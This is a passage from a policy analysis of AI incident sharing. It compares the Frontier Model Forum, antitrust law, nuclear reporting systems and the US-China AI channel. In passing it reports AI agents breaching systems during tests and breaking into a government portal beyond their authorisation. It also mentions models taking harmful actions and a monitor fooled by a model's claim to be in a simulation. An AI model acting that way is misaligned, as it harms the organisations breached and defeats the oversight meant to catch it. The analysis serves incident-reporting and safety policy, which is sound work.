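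The 2026 test breaches would have been a good occasion to share information through the Forum. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all members, so they already had a confidential channel when the first breach happened in January. The agreement might have covered what the models did, since it includes cyberattacks and models acting on their own. It fits the contractor's open network less well, because that was neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. The warnings known to the public came from the contractor and the companies' public posts. The companies may also have talked through the Forum, but those exchanges are confidential, so outsiders would not necessarily know.

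Sharing could not have helped until somebody noticed the breaches, but a peer review might have helped sooner. If an engineer from another developer had visited in February and asked to see how the test network was sealed, there is a fair chance someone would have found the open connection. Visitors from another company would see much that their hosts would rather hide, but competing power companies have accepted this for decades. Amodei has proposed that developers instead admit independent evaluators, with access much like an employee's, which would avoid some of this exposure to competitors.

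### Are there too few developers?

The Forum took twenty months to go from its founding to a signed agreement, although six companies should find it easier to agree than a larger group would. It spent about a year of that time working out the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. INPO was founded nine months after the accident. The comparison is a little unfair because the utilities had just seen a reactor melt, while the Forum's members signed before anything comparable had happened to them. Still, it suggests that the number of parties matters less than how much they want an agreement.

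Companies outside the six also matter. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, and all the smaller developers are outside the Forum, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Irregular, which had the most useful information in July, is also outside it. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. Until it does, a start-up could repeat a mistake that the six had already warned each other about.

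The Forum has so few members that it is hard to hide which one a report came from. Removing the names, as Brundage and colleagues proposed, may not be enough. Suppose the Forum sent its members an unsigned account of a model that broke into a company during a test. Each member could rule out itself, which would leave five. If the model was one that customers could use to write software, and a particular contractor supplied the test, only one or two might remain. Removing these details would protect the source, but the other developers need them to know what to check.

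The nuclear industry mostly shares information without anonymity. The NRC publishes event reports that name the plant, and American plants still file them. INPO's reviewers also know which plant they are reviewing. Plants are protected because readers have agreed on what they may do with the information, and the Forum's list of permitted uses takes the same approach. Anonymity is probably more useful for a digest that goes to a wide audience, where a lesson such as "check that your contractor's test network is closed" doesn't need a named source. Adding more developers, testing firms and cloud companies would also make it harder to guess who reported an incident, but each new member would be another possible source of leaks.

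Rivalry is harder to overcome than the fear of being identified, because a company may not want to help its competitors even if its reports are anonymous. Sharing can still be in its interest, since a safety failure at any developer can bring stricter rules for all of them. Many useful reports, like the one about Irregular's network, also reveal nothing about how to build a better model. Neither argument is very convincing when a failure comes from a company's own training methods. In those cases, the only way to get a report may be for a government to require it.

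### Competition law

American competition law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Companies can break it by swapping information about prices or by agreeing to hold back products, and a conversation about safety could lead to either. If Anthropic tells OpenAI that a model has a dangerous flaw, OpenAI may also learn that the model will be late. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on what competitors may do together. When aicentral wrote, the government had asked for comments on new guidelines but had not issued any.

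Just Security argues that company lawyers are therefore reluctant to let researchers call their counterparts at other companies. It quotes Meserole, who testified that the Forum's members had been very cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article's writers helped develop the proposal behind a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious. But Meserole's example is still good evidence, because all six companies wanted to cooperate on this issue.

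Enforcement officials see antitrust law as much less of an obstacle. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects statements by current and former officials, who mostly think existing law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward of the Department of Justice offered a meeting to any developer with a specific concern. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He suspects that the large companies want to keep out challengers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, similarly worries that the leading companies will write safety rules to protect their lead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

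The developers disagree about whether they need an exemption. Amodei has asked the government to consider one. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for one, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Part of the disagreement comes from treating incident sharing and coordinated slowdowns as the same activity. Telling a rival about an incident is close to what companies have long done with cyberattacks. The US government said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break competition law, and Congress passed an exemption for it the following year. Agreeing with a rival to delay a model is much riskier legally, since it can look like a cartel limiting its output. An incident database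 requires only sharing, so it avoids most of the legal problems of a coordinated slowdown.

The U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt both. Companies could exchange information in good faith about six kinds of AI security risk, including weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over a model. The risk would only have to be potential, so an incident that hurt nobody could qualify. A recipient would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that safety was all but an insubstantial part of their purpose. They still could not discuss prices or divide up the market.

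New guidelines would be quicker than a law but would protect companies less, because they would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. This is a practical concern, since Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI down. Even the bill would cover only American law, so a developer in Europe or Asia would need its own legal advice before joining in. The sponsors had reportedly got their text into the annual defence bill by mid-September. Two months later, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors whether companies needed any exemption.

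In a statement released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI supported the bill, arguing that companies with legal cover would "lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a good reason to pass the bill even if the legal risk is small. If developers still shared little afterwards, it would be fairly clear that rivalry had been the real obstacle.

### Feeding a government database

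INPO's reporting runs alongside the NRC's reports and the IRS and has never replaced them. The NRC reviews events itself, and a plant that has told INPO about an event still has to tell the NRC. Operators get lessons sooner and in more detail through their own association, while governments get reports they can check and act on. INPO also works publicly with the NRC and contributes part of its national report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

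The Forum would be an even poorer substitute for a government database. Its six members are all American companies. Services Australia, whose portal an OpenAI agent broke into, could not have learned anything from it, and neither could a hospital or a foreign regulator. The Forum treats sharing among companies and reporting to governments as separate tools, and says it is exploring ways to share with governments too.

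The Forum also wants to keep near misses mostly in voluntary channels, because it argues that broad reporting duties would overwhelm officials with trivial cases and make companies share less. The first concern is reasonable, given how few reports the IRS can usefully handle. The second is harder to reconcile with nuclear power, where American plants must report many events that hurt nobody and still share them through INPO. The Forum's members are not neutral on this, since they would have to file the reports.

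The Forum has a point when it warns that a discussion between companies should not in itself create a duty to report, because companies would then be safest saying nothing to anyone. Under the nuclear rules, the event creates the duty. A plant has to report a stuck valve whether or not it has told INPO, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet among its peers. An AI law could work the same way. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would require developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents. A federal office that received those reports could pass the important ones abroad.

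The antitrust bill would be of limited help to such a database. Companies that wanted to delay a model together would first have to describe the specific risk to the Department of Justice in writing. Other governments could need that warning, but the bill allows the department to use the notice only to decide whether to go to court to stop the companies. If Congress wants the warning to reach safety officials at home or abroad, it will have to change that clause or require a separate report.

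## Security-sensitive and proprietary information

A government might hold back an AI incident report because readers could learn how to repeat the incident, or because a company could lose a commercial secret. In nuclear power, governments keep most security matters out of the safety exchange, but they share commercial secrets with each other and keep them from the public. For AI, sharing sensitive information among governments while keeping it from the public would work better than leaving it out of the exchange.

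### What the nuclear safety exchange leaves out

In the nuclear industry, safety means preventing accidents, while security means preventing theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts. The IAEA excludes security experience from its safety guide on operating experience, although it thinks many of the guide's recommendations would also apply to security. Its main reason is that some security information may have to stay secret under the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material.

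Safety and security information overlap, because the same guide's definition of an event includes deliberate and unauthorised acts that matter for safety. Suppose an intruder cuts a cable at a power plant, and an emergency pump fails because its backup supply ran along the same route. A regulator could still usefully warn other countries about the shared route without explaining how the intruder got past the fence.

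Blame may be another reason to keep the two apart. The IAEA wants plants to have a "just culture", in which managers do not punish staff for honest mistakes but also do not tolerate destructive acts. A plant can expect a frank report from an operator who misread a gauge but not from a saboteur, and the police may not want anyone else to write a report on the sabotage before the trial.

### The Incident and Trafficking Database

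The IAEA runs a separate exchange, the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB), for radioactive material that has been stolen, lost or smuggled. It opened in 1995, after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. Since 2000 it has also covered lost material, unauthorised disposal and the discovery of uncontrolled material. Countries can also report scams in which someone offers harmless material for sale as if it were nuclear. But the ITDB does not cover everything that the safety guide leaves out. For example, a case in which an intruder cut a cable but took nothing would not clearly fall within its scope.

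The ITDB has 145 participating states, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), about four times as many as the IRS. Countries without reactors still have radioactive sources in their hospitals and scrapyards. An AI database would probably attract a similar membership, with many countries where incidents can happen but few that have a frontier developer.

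The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States’ Points of Contact* (2023) describe how states report incidents. Each state appoints a point of contact, who gathers information from bodies such as the police, customs and the nuclear regulator, and files a two-part form. Part 1 gives the date, place and type of incident, the material involved, and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 contains the narrative. The reporting state can restrict Part 2, and other states then see only Part 1 until it lifts the restriction. Participating international organisations never see Part 2.

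Each of the 145 states can have up to five users, for a maximum of 725. Users may pass reports to officials in their own country who need them for nuclear security, but may not publish another state's information without its consent. The public gets a yearly sheet of statistics.

Reporting to the database is voluntary. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025, according to NucNet, and the IAEA counted 32 in 2024. Many of the others may have had nothing to report, but an outsider can't tell which. Reported incidents rose from 147 to 236, which the IAEA attributed to states reporting old cases late. The IAEA encourages states to report within 24 hours if possible, but acknowledges that they rarely do. Participants did not agree on a suitable definition of trafficking until 2015, twenty years after the database opened.

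Even so, the basic facts have produced useful lessons. States have reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, and almost 55 percent of those thefts happened during transport. A government can conclude from these figures alone that it should guard shipments more closely, though it would need the narratives to find out how the thieves operated.

Many of the incidents in the database may not be crimes. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 359 incidents, or nearly 8 percent, were likely connected with trafficking or malicious use. In the others, the intent was unclear or probably innocent. A security database can therefore contain many cases that look much like safety failures.

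### Why AI incidents are hard to divide

The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal crosses the boundary that the nuclear sector draws between safety and security. It was a safety failure for OpenAI, because its agent exceeded its authorisation, and a security breach and possibly a crime for Services Australia. If there had been separate exchanges for safety and security, a report might have gone to the wrong one, or each might have received only part of the account.

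Withholding the security-sensitive part of the account would also remove more of what engineers need than in the cable example, where the intruder's route and the plant's design fault were separate facts. In the Medicare case, an engineer who wants to know why the agent misbehaved has to know what it tried, what stopped it and what it did next, and those same details describe how to break into the portal.

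Dangerous biological information is even harder to handle. Suppose someone words a request in a way that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, and the chatbot gives them workable instructions for making a virus more dangerous. A full safety report would include the wording, which a reader could use to get the instructions from the same model, and the answer, which contains them. If the report leaves out both, other developers learn only that somebody's safeguards failed. The wording and the answer are both dual-use, but the answer is much less useful to defenders.

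Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, who compiled a guide to AI incident reporting and say they are not experts, warn against sharing information about active security or misuse threats before someone has fixed them. They also say that some incident reports could advance research into dangerous capabilities. This is a problem for near misses, because anyone who reads that a model unexpectedly managed to do something harmful also learns that it can be done.

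Sharing still has wide support. Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, in which 76 percent of 51 respondents strongly agreed that developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other. In the same survey, 53 percent of 38 respondents strongly agreed that developers should share threat intelligence and information about security incidents with each other. The questions and numbers of respondents differ, so the gap is only weak evidence that people are warier about sharing security information. McGregor would nevertheless begin with security incidents, whereas the nuclear agencies built their operating experience exchange around safety.

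### What companies left out in 2026

The six incident reports that OpenAI published in September 2026 show that a report can omit many details and still be useful. After reading about the model that used exposed API keys, another developer can check its own models for the same behaviour without knowing which keys were used or where the model found them.

OpenAI left the Medicare break-in out of those reports. It had good reason to keep the method from the public so soon after Services Australia confirmed the flaw, but much less reason to keep the whole incident from other governments. A confidential warning could have helped them even without naming the country or the page.

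Irregular, by contrast, left out the total number of breaches that came from its open test network. It may have had contractual reasons, but the total would not have helped an attacker, and governments could have used it to learn whether there were more victims to look for. Whoever decides what to remove from an AI report should have to say which danger each omission prevents, so that a company can't use security as a reason to leave out whatever is embarrassing.

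### How the software industry handles the same problem

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, used for flaws in software, is a third way of handling dangerous details. The person who finds a flaw first tells the software's owner in private, and both keep quiet during an embargo while the owner prepares a fix. Once the fix is available, one or both of them publish an account of the flaw, so that users know to install the fix and can check whether anyone has already exploited the flaw. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it expires even if there is no fix. Otherwise, an owner could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and never repair it.

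| | IRS | ITDB | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | A national coordinator | A state's point of contact | Whoever finds the flaw |
| Who reads the details first | Approved officials, operators and vendors | Up to five users per state, unless the reporting state restricts the narrative | The software's owner |
| What the public gets | A digest every few years | Yearly statistics | An account of the flaw, usually after a fix |

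This is the only one of the three methods in which secrecy normally has an end date. It works because the details become much less dangerous once a fix exists, at least for people who install the fix. It would suit the flaw in the Medicare portal and the open connection in Irregular's network, since each had an owner who could fix it.

Embargoing a report until a fix is ready works less well for a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's reruns, newer models still sometimes took severely harmful actions, so an embargo that lasted until the company had a complete fix might never end. A fix also does not reach every downloaded copy of a model with published weights. And correcting a chatbot that has given out biological instructions does not make those instructions less dangerous.

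Coordinated disclosure also starts from a flaw that may not have been exploited yet, while an incident report starts from something that happened. An incident can have several causes that different parties are responsible for, or a cause that nobody has found. Brundage and colleagues described incident sharing as closely related to coordinated disclosure but distinct from it, which seems right. An AI incident database could borrow the embargo and deadline from coordinated disclosure when someone can fix the cause of an incident, but it would need other rules for the rest.

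### Trade secrets did not stop the nuclear exchange

Some text is missing from the published version of *International Response To Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A notice on the cover explains that the NRC had found some of the information to be "foreign proprietary" and that publishing it could have seriously compromised the NRC's ability to obtain more. The NRC had still received the information, and GAO had been able to include it in the unpublished version of the report. The IAEA and the NEA were also working on an agreement to exchange reports routinely while limiting the distribution of some proprietary information.

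The deletions show that foreign sources shared some sensitive information, but not how much they held back. "Foreign proprietary" does not necessarily refer to a company's trade secrets. Under the NRC's current rules, set out in eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, anything that a foreign source submits in confidence counts as commercial or financial information. If the rules were similar in 1985, some of the deleted text may have been information that a foreign government simply preferred not to make public.

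The Westinghouse report on the stuck valve at Beznau is a clearer case because it was a manufacturer's own document. Commercial secrecy did not stop the NRC from mailing it to American plants, though the NRC did so only after Three Mile Island.

The NRC has a procedure for companies that want it to withhold information from the public, and an AI authority could copy most of it. The company marks the pages and submits a sworn statement describing the specific harm that disclosure would cause. Having to swear to a specific harm might lead companies to claim fewer secrets. As far as possible, the company puts the sensitive information in a separate document so that the rest can be public. The NRC checks whether the information is confidential, then weighs the company's competitive position against the public's right to know. It can refuse the request. If it withholds the material, it can still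 let other officials or contractors inspect it under a protective agreement.

### What is more sensitive in AI

An account of how a developer trained a model may be more useful to a rival than an account of how a manufacturer designed a valve. The rival would need a factory and probably a regulator's approval to use the valve design, but it could try a training method on computers it already has. Many incident reports, like those about Irregular's network, don't need to describe the training method. Leaving it out is harder when the training itself caused the behaviour, as may be true of the models that explained away evidence that their targets were real.

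Prompts, the written instructions people give a model, can be sensitive. A developer's standing instructions to its own model may be a commercial secret, and a user's prompt that defeats the safeguards is dual-use. A report may have to include both, because the failure can depend on how they interact. The NRC's separate document would work for the developer's instructions. The user's prompt needs tighter protection than a trade secret, because a leak could hurt people outside the company.

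A report would rarely need to include a model's weights. It might need to describe the model's internal workings or the monitors that watch for misbehaviour, and a reader could use a description of a monitor's blind spot to evade that monitor. Anthropic published such a weakness when it explained that a new monitor had accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. Other developers with similar monitors needed to know this, and an attacker could have benefited only by getting a model into the same situation.

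AI incident reports may involve user data, which has no close equivalent in reports of nuclear equipment failures. If a companion chatbot allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, the evidence is largely the teenager's private messages. A government might have no right to send those abroad, whatever the company agreed to. Under the ITDB's rules, states should leave out personal information about people involved in an incident. For an AI incident, the developer could summarise the conversation and describe how the model's answers changed over time. The summary would lose some detail that an engineer would want, but foreign officials have little need for the original messages.

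### How much to share, and where to keep it

The ITDB's two-part form is a good starting point for tiered access, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. How much readers can learn from the basic facts depends on the fault. One line about the contractor's open network would have been enough for the test breaches, but readers would learn almost nothing from the basic facts about a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards.

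Safety staff at other developers most need such a prompt, because they can test it on their own models. Most foreign officials could do nothing with it. A sensible system would therefore base access on what a reader can do with the information, even if an engineer then sees more than a minister. Canada does something similar with ITDB reports. It sends police, intelligence and border officers the cases that are or may be malicious, while a smaller group reads all the reports for lessons.

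Originator control, which lets the reporting state decide who else may receive a report, makes filing less risky but can stop a warning from reaching the people in danger. ITDB information is for official use, which causes few problems when the readers are customs officers. But many of the organisations that an AI agent might break into are private companies. If an official needed a foreign government's permission before warning each of them, the warning could arrive too late. Members could avoid this by attaching to every report a short warning that recipients may pass on freely.

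Delaying the release of details is the easiest of these remedies both to agree on and to neglect. A state can restrict Part 2 of an ITDB report indefinitely, and the official who restricted it may have changed jobs by the time the danger has passed. An AI database could adopt the kind of deadline used in software vulnerability disclosure. Members would receive the full account on a fixed date unless the reporting government renewed the restriction and gave a reason. The government could keep renewing the restriction on biological instructions indefinitely.

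All of this assumes that the database stays secure. Criminals and intelligence services would want a collection of working prompts and unrepaired weaknesses. If the database had as many users as the ITDB allows, an attacker could get in through one careless official out of several hundred. The attacker might also be an AI agent, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into a government portal and Hugging Face.

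The IAEA protects the ITDB with two-factor login, but the more important precaution is limiting what the shared area contains. It excludes information that a state or the IAEA designates as confidential, and the IAEA stores confidential documents separately from the incident record. An AI database could likewise hold only the basic facts of each incident and the name of an office to contact for more information. A thief would then get a list of incidents without the methods involved. Someone could still steal the methods from the files of developers and national authorities, but not all at once.

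Withholding the details from the international database would make patterns harder to notice. An analyst who saw four separate breaches, each with a restricted narrative, might not realise that the same contractor had built all four tests. The basic facts should therefore include the contractor, the shared software and the kind of access the model had, even if a company would rather not name its suppliers.

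For the most dangerous prompts, a government could offer to run a test instead of putting the prompt in the database. Its specialists would try the prompt on another developer's model, with that developer's permission, and tell the developer whether its safeguards held. If they failed, the developer would probably need to see the prompt eventually to fix the problem, but the government would then be sharing it only with a company that needed it.

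## Sharing between rival governments: the Soviet bloc in 1985 and China in 2026

Even with its most dangerous details removed, an incident report shows a foreign government where another country's systems have failed. Allies may not mind this much, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are rivals. American officials faced a similar problem with nuclear plants in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union agreed to join the IAEA's new reporting system and they had to decide whether the United States should join too.

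### Why the United States hesitated

In 1985 there were two nuclear reporting systems. The NEA ran one for its members, all industrialised countries. The IAEA had started the other in 1983, and it was also open to developing countries and the Soviet bloc. According to GAO's 1985 audit, the NEA system included 13 countries with 77 percent of the world's power reactors. The United States shared operating experience on about 80 percent of the world's power reactors through that system and the NRC's agreements with individual countries. Most of the other 20 percent were in the Eastern bloc.

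Officials at the NRC and the State Department thought the IAEA system would duplicate the NEA's. They also expected the Soviet Union to receive the results of costly American analysis and send little back. They wanted a Soviet commitment to contribute meaningful information, and an agreement between the IAEA and the NEA to avoid duplicating work.

The NRC added that Soviet reports would be of little use because Soviet reactors worked differently and Americans knew so little about them. The lack of knowledge is an odd reason, since a reporting system was one way to learn more. There was also some evidence that reports could be useful despite the differences between reactors. In September 1983, at a joint meeting of the two agencies, the Soviet Union reported a serious accident for the first time. A fire at a plant in Armenia the year before had knocked out both the plant's ordinary controls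 and its safety controls. GAO noted similarities to a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, a plant in Alabama.

The complaint about fairness was more reasonable. The NRC pointed out that it published American operating experience widely, so the Soviet Union could already read it, while the Americans could not read the Soviet equivalent. But since the American reports were already public, the United States denied the Soviet Union very little by staying out of the IAEA system.

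### What changed after Chernobyl

The Soviet Union joined the IAEA-IRS in September 1984, and the United States joined in August 1985, eight months before the Chernobyl accident. These dates come from *Nouvelle orientation de l'action coopérative pour la sûreté nucléaire (AIEA-IRS)*, an article by Tolstykh that the IAEA published in the winter of 1986. GAO's audit came out a month after the United States joined but still described the country as undecided. In May 1986, GAO told Congress that the United States had since agreed to take part.

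The Americans joined through the NEA rather than directly, which probably partly met both of their conditions. According to Tolstykh, the two systems cooperated reciprocally, adjusting for the number of reactors on each side. OECD countries had about three reactors for every one elsewhere. By November 1986 the IAEA system held 247 reports, 59 of them from outside the OECD. This ratio of 3.2 to 1 means each side had contributed roughly in proportion to its reactors. The NEA's own system had received more than 450 reports by March 1984, which suggests that Western countries passed on only part of what they told each other. Tolstykh does not say how many of the 59 reports were Soviet.

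Chernobyl's main effect was on emergency warnings. The Soviet Union took two days to notify the IAEA, and by then radiation had spread over much of Europe. The IAEA's existing guidelines on notifying other countries were not binding. Five months after the accident, countries began signing two binding conventions, on early notification and emergency assistance. Between 1981 and 1984, the United States had tried and failed to get a convention on assistance. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report on the international response to Chernobyl, points out that neither convention dealt with preventing accidents. Expert groups recommended better and faster reports and more thorough analysis for the reporting system, but sharing remained voluntary.

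The notification convention also leaves room for delay. It covers releases of radioactive material that could matter for safety in another country, and France and Italy objected that a government could decide a release did not matter and not report it. The State Department thought a precise threshold would be worse, because officials would have to do calculations with poor data before warning anyone. The convention does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear weapons states said they would voluntarily report accidents at military facilities.

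Personal contacts helped where there was no procedure. About four days after the accident, Soviet citizens working at the IAEA unofficially approached American colleagues about buying large quantities of a plastic film that could be sprayed on the ground to hold radioactive material in place. The Americans gave them a manufacturer's address, and the Soviets reportedly bought the film.

### Allies first, rivals later

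The NEA countries had therefore been exchanging reports for more than four years before the Soviet Union took part in the IAEA system. The two agencies used essentially the same reporting criteria, which they had developed with American help, so the newcomers joined a system that already worked. Western governments could also act as a group, through the NEA, in dealing with the Soviet bloc.

The disadvantage was that the United States had little reason to hurry once it had access to 80 percent of the world's reactors, and Chernobyl was among the other 20 percent. Western experts knew too little about Chernobyl's type of reactor to assess its safety. Earlier Soviet membership might not have changed this, because a country could join and still report very little. Even in 1991, the public could not find out how many safety incidents had occurred at foreign reactors or how serious they had been,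 according to a later GAO report also titled *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991).

A multilateral system may also survive political quarrels better than a bilateral one. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged information on reactor safety directly until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The talks did not resume until after the 1985 summit, according to the NRC's *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*. During this break, the Soviet Union reported the Armenian fire at a meeting that two international agencies had organised. This is only one example, but it is a good reason not to let an AI exchange depend entirely on relations between Washington and Beijing.

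### The channel announced in September 2026

President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are short and nearly identical. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November", and the Chinese State Council wrote "in November".

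The American and Chinese statements also use different names for the subject. The Chinese statement refers to AI, while the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for it. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use that term. The difference hardly matters in a press release, but it could matter if someone later has to specify which systems the channel covers. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

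Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development and said it would cover serious incidents involving each country's models. Neither government seems to have said publicly what counts as serious. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel.

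The channel's most obvious use is to prevent misunderstandings. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who worries about AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese health ministry instead of an Australian statistics portal, Beijing could easily have taken it for American espionage.

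This makes the channel much more like the 1986 notification convention than like the IRS. To prevent a crisis, an American official might only need to tell a Chinese counterpart which company's agent was responsible and that the company had stopped it. A Chinese developer could learn almost nothing from that call about avoiding the same failure.

A government may also find it hard to believe a rival's warning. After Chernobyl, neighbouring countries could measure the radiation themselves, but an agent that has escaped its developer's control and one sent by an intelligence service might leave similar traces on a server. A warning would be most convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything, but OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Australian break-in.

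### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They discussed AI, among other subjects. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

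The official Chinese accounts were more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China also said both sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

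The leaders therefore exchanged views on AI in November, which might satisfy the September statements. But press coverage up to late November contains no mention of a separate session of the dialogue and no sign that the channel was in use. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The dispute between the United States and China over chips could still hinder cooperation. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology a few days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The two governments kept talking anyway, which the United States and the Soviet Union did not do over nuclear safety after 1979. So far, Washington and Beijing have not had to use the channel for an incident that embarrassed either of them.

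### Neither government has much to send

A channel between governments is useful only if each government hears about incidents from its own companies. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin argue that leading companies in the United States and China do not give their governments the information those governments would need to share.

No US federal law or regulation requires developers to report safety incidents, although a few states have begun to require it. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and doesn't require them to notify a regulator. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a government working group, is developing ways to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, but it is not a regulator. The main federal body that tests AI models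 has a budget of only $15 million a year.

The Chinese government has much more power over its companies, but several ministries and agencies share that power, and some of them lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work in private research institutes, which have no authority to demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs. An official might therefore be able to order a company to hand over its records but not be able to tell whether they were complete.

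The IAEA had entry conditions that dealt with this problem. According to Tolstykh, a country could join the reporting system only if it had, or planned to have, a nuclear safety regulator and a national system for collecting event reports. It also had to make a specific body responsible for informing the IAEA. The United States and China might pass an AI version of this test today, but only because plans would be enough. It might be worth having a stricter version that required each government to name the office that receives company reports before it could use the channel. Both governments would then have to decide which office that is, which they have so far been able to avoid.

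American officials might also repeat the NRC's argument that a rival's reports are not worth much, though it would be weaker for AI than it was for reactors. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an American laboratory could download a model and try to reproduce a reported failure, which nobody could do with a Soviet reactor. If Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of American ones, the two countries' models may also share some faults.

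China would find it harder to check American reports, because the most advanced American models run only on their developers' computers. But Chinese developers can read the incident accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. As in 1985, the United States is the more open side, and refusing to share would keep less from China than it might seem.

### A proposal for a bilateral system

A short policy paper, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, suggests how the two countries could report incidents to each other. Its proposal is more specific than anything either government has announced.

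| | Early Notification Convention | US–China channel | Proposed bilateral system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a report | A release of radioactive material that could matter for safety in another country | A serious incident, not publicly defined | Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour |
| Time to report | Promptly | Promptly | 48 hours |
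| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes, for countries that have joined | Neither side has said | No |

Each report would describe the model, the kind of failure, whether anyone had contained it, its effects, and what would happen next. This is enough for another government to start looking for the same fault, and more than California's form covers. According to the proposal, reporting is likely to work best if it is voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, as it is between countries in the IRS.

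The thresholds are less convincing because they depend on damage, so they would exclude an AI counterpart of Davis-Besse. The $200,000 threshold is also low, at one five-thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage that can make an incident catastrophic under California's law. A software agent that took an online shop down for a day could exceed it, even if nobody learned anything from the incident. Britain's test for nuclear events, which is whether anybody learned something new, would suit AI better.

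The State Department's objection to a precise threshold for radioactive releases applies here too, because a government may not know within 48 hours how much money an incident has cost. The proposal also counts the 48 hours from the incident, not from its discovery, so OpenAI would have missed the deadline in Australia before it knew of the break-in. An early notice followed by a fuller report, as in the nuclear rules, would be more realistic.

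Developers from both countries would review the reports together. This is probably the hardest part to achieve, because American developers would be reluctant to let the Chinese companies they accuse of copying their models read about their failures. In the IRS, government-approved officials and specialists do this work, which rivals would probably find easier to accept.

### What countries without frontier developers could offer

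Reciprocity was fairly simple in the nuclear system because nearly every member had reactors. In November 1986, 22 of the 26 IAEA members with operating nuclear plants took part in the reporting system, and two more attended its meetings. A country with one plant would receive far more reports than it sent, but it would eventually have something to report.

Frontier AI is much more concentrated. Lee and Hedlin cite Stanford's AI Index, which counted 59 notable models from American developers last year and one from Britain. Most countries have no frontier developer and may never have one. They could join as observers, as countries without reactors can in the IRS, but a database in which two or three governments supplied nearly everything might not last. Officials in Washington could complain, as in 1985, that others were getting the results of expensive work for free.

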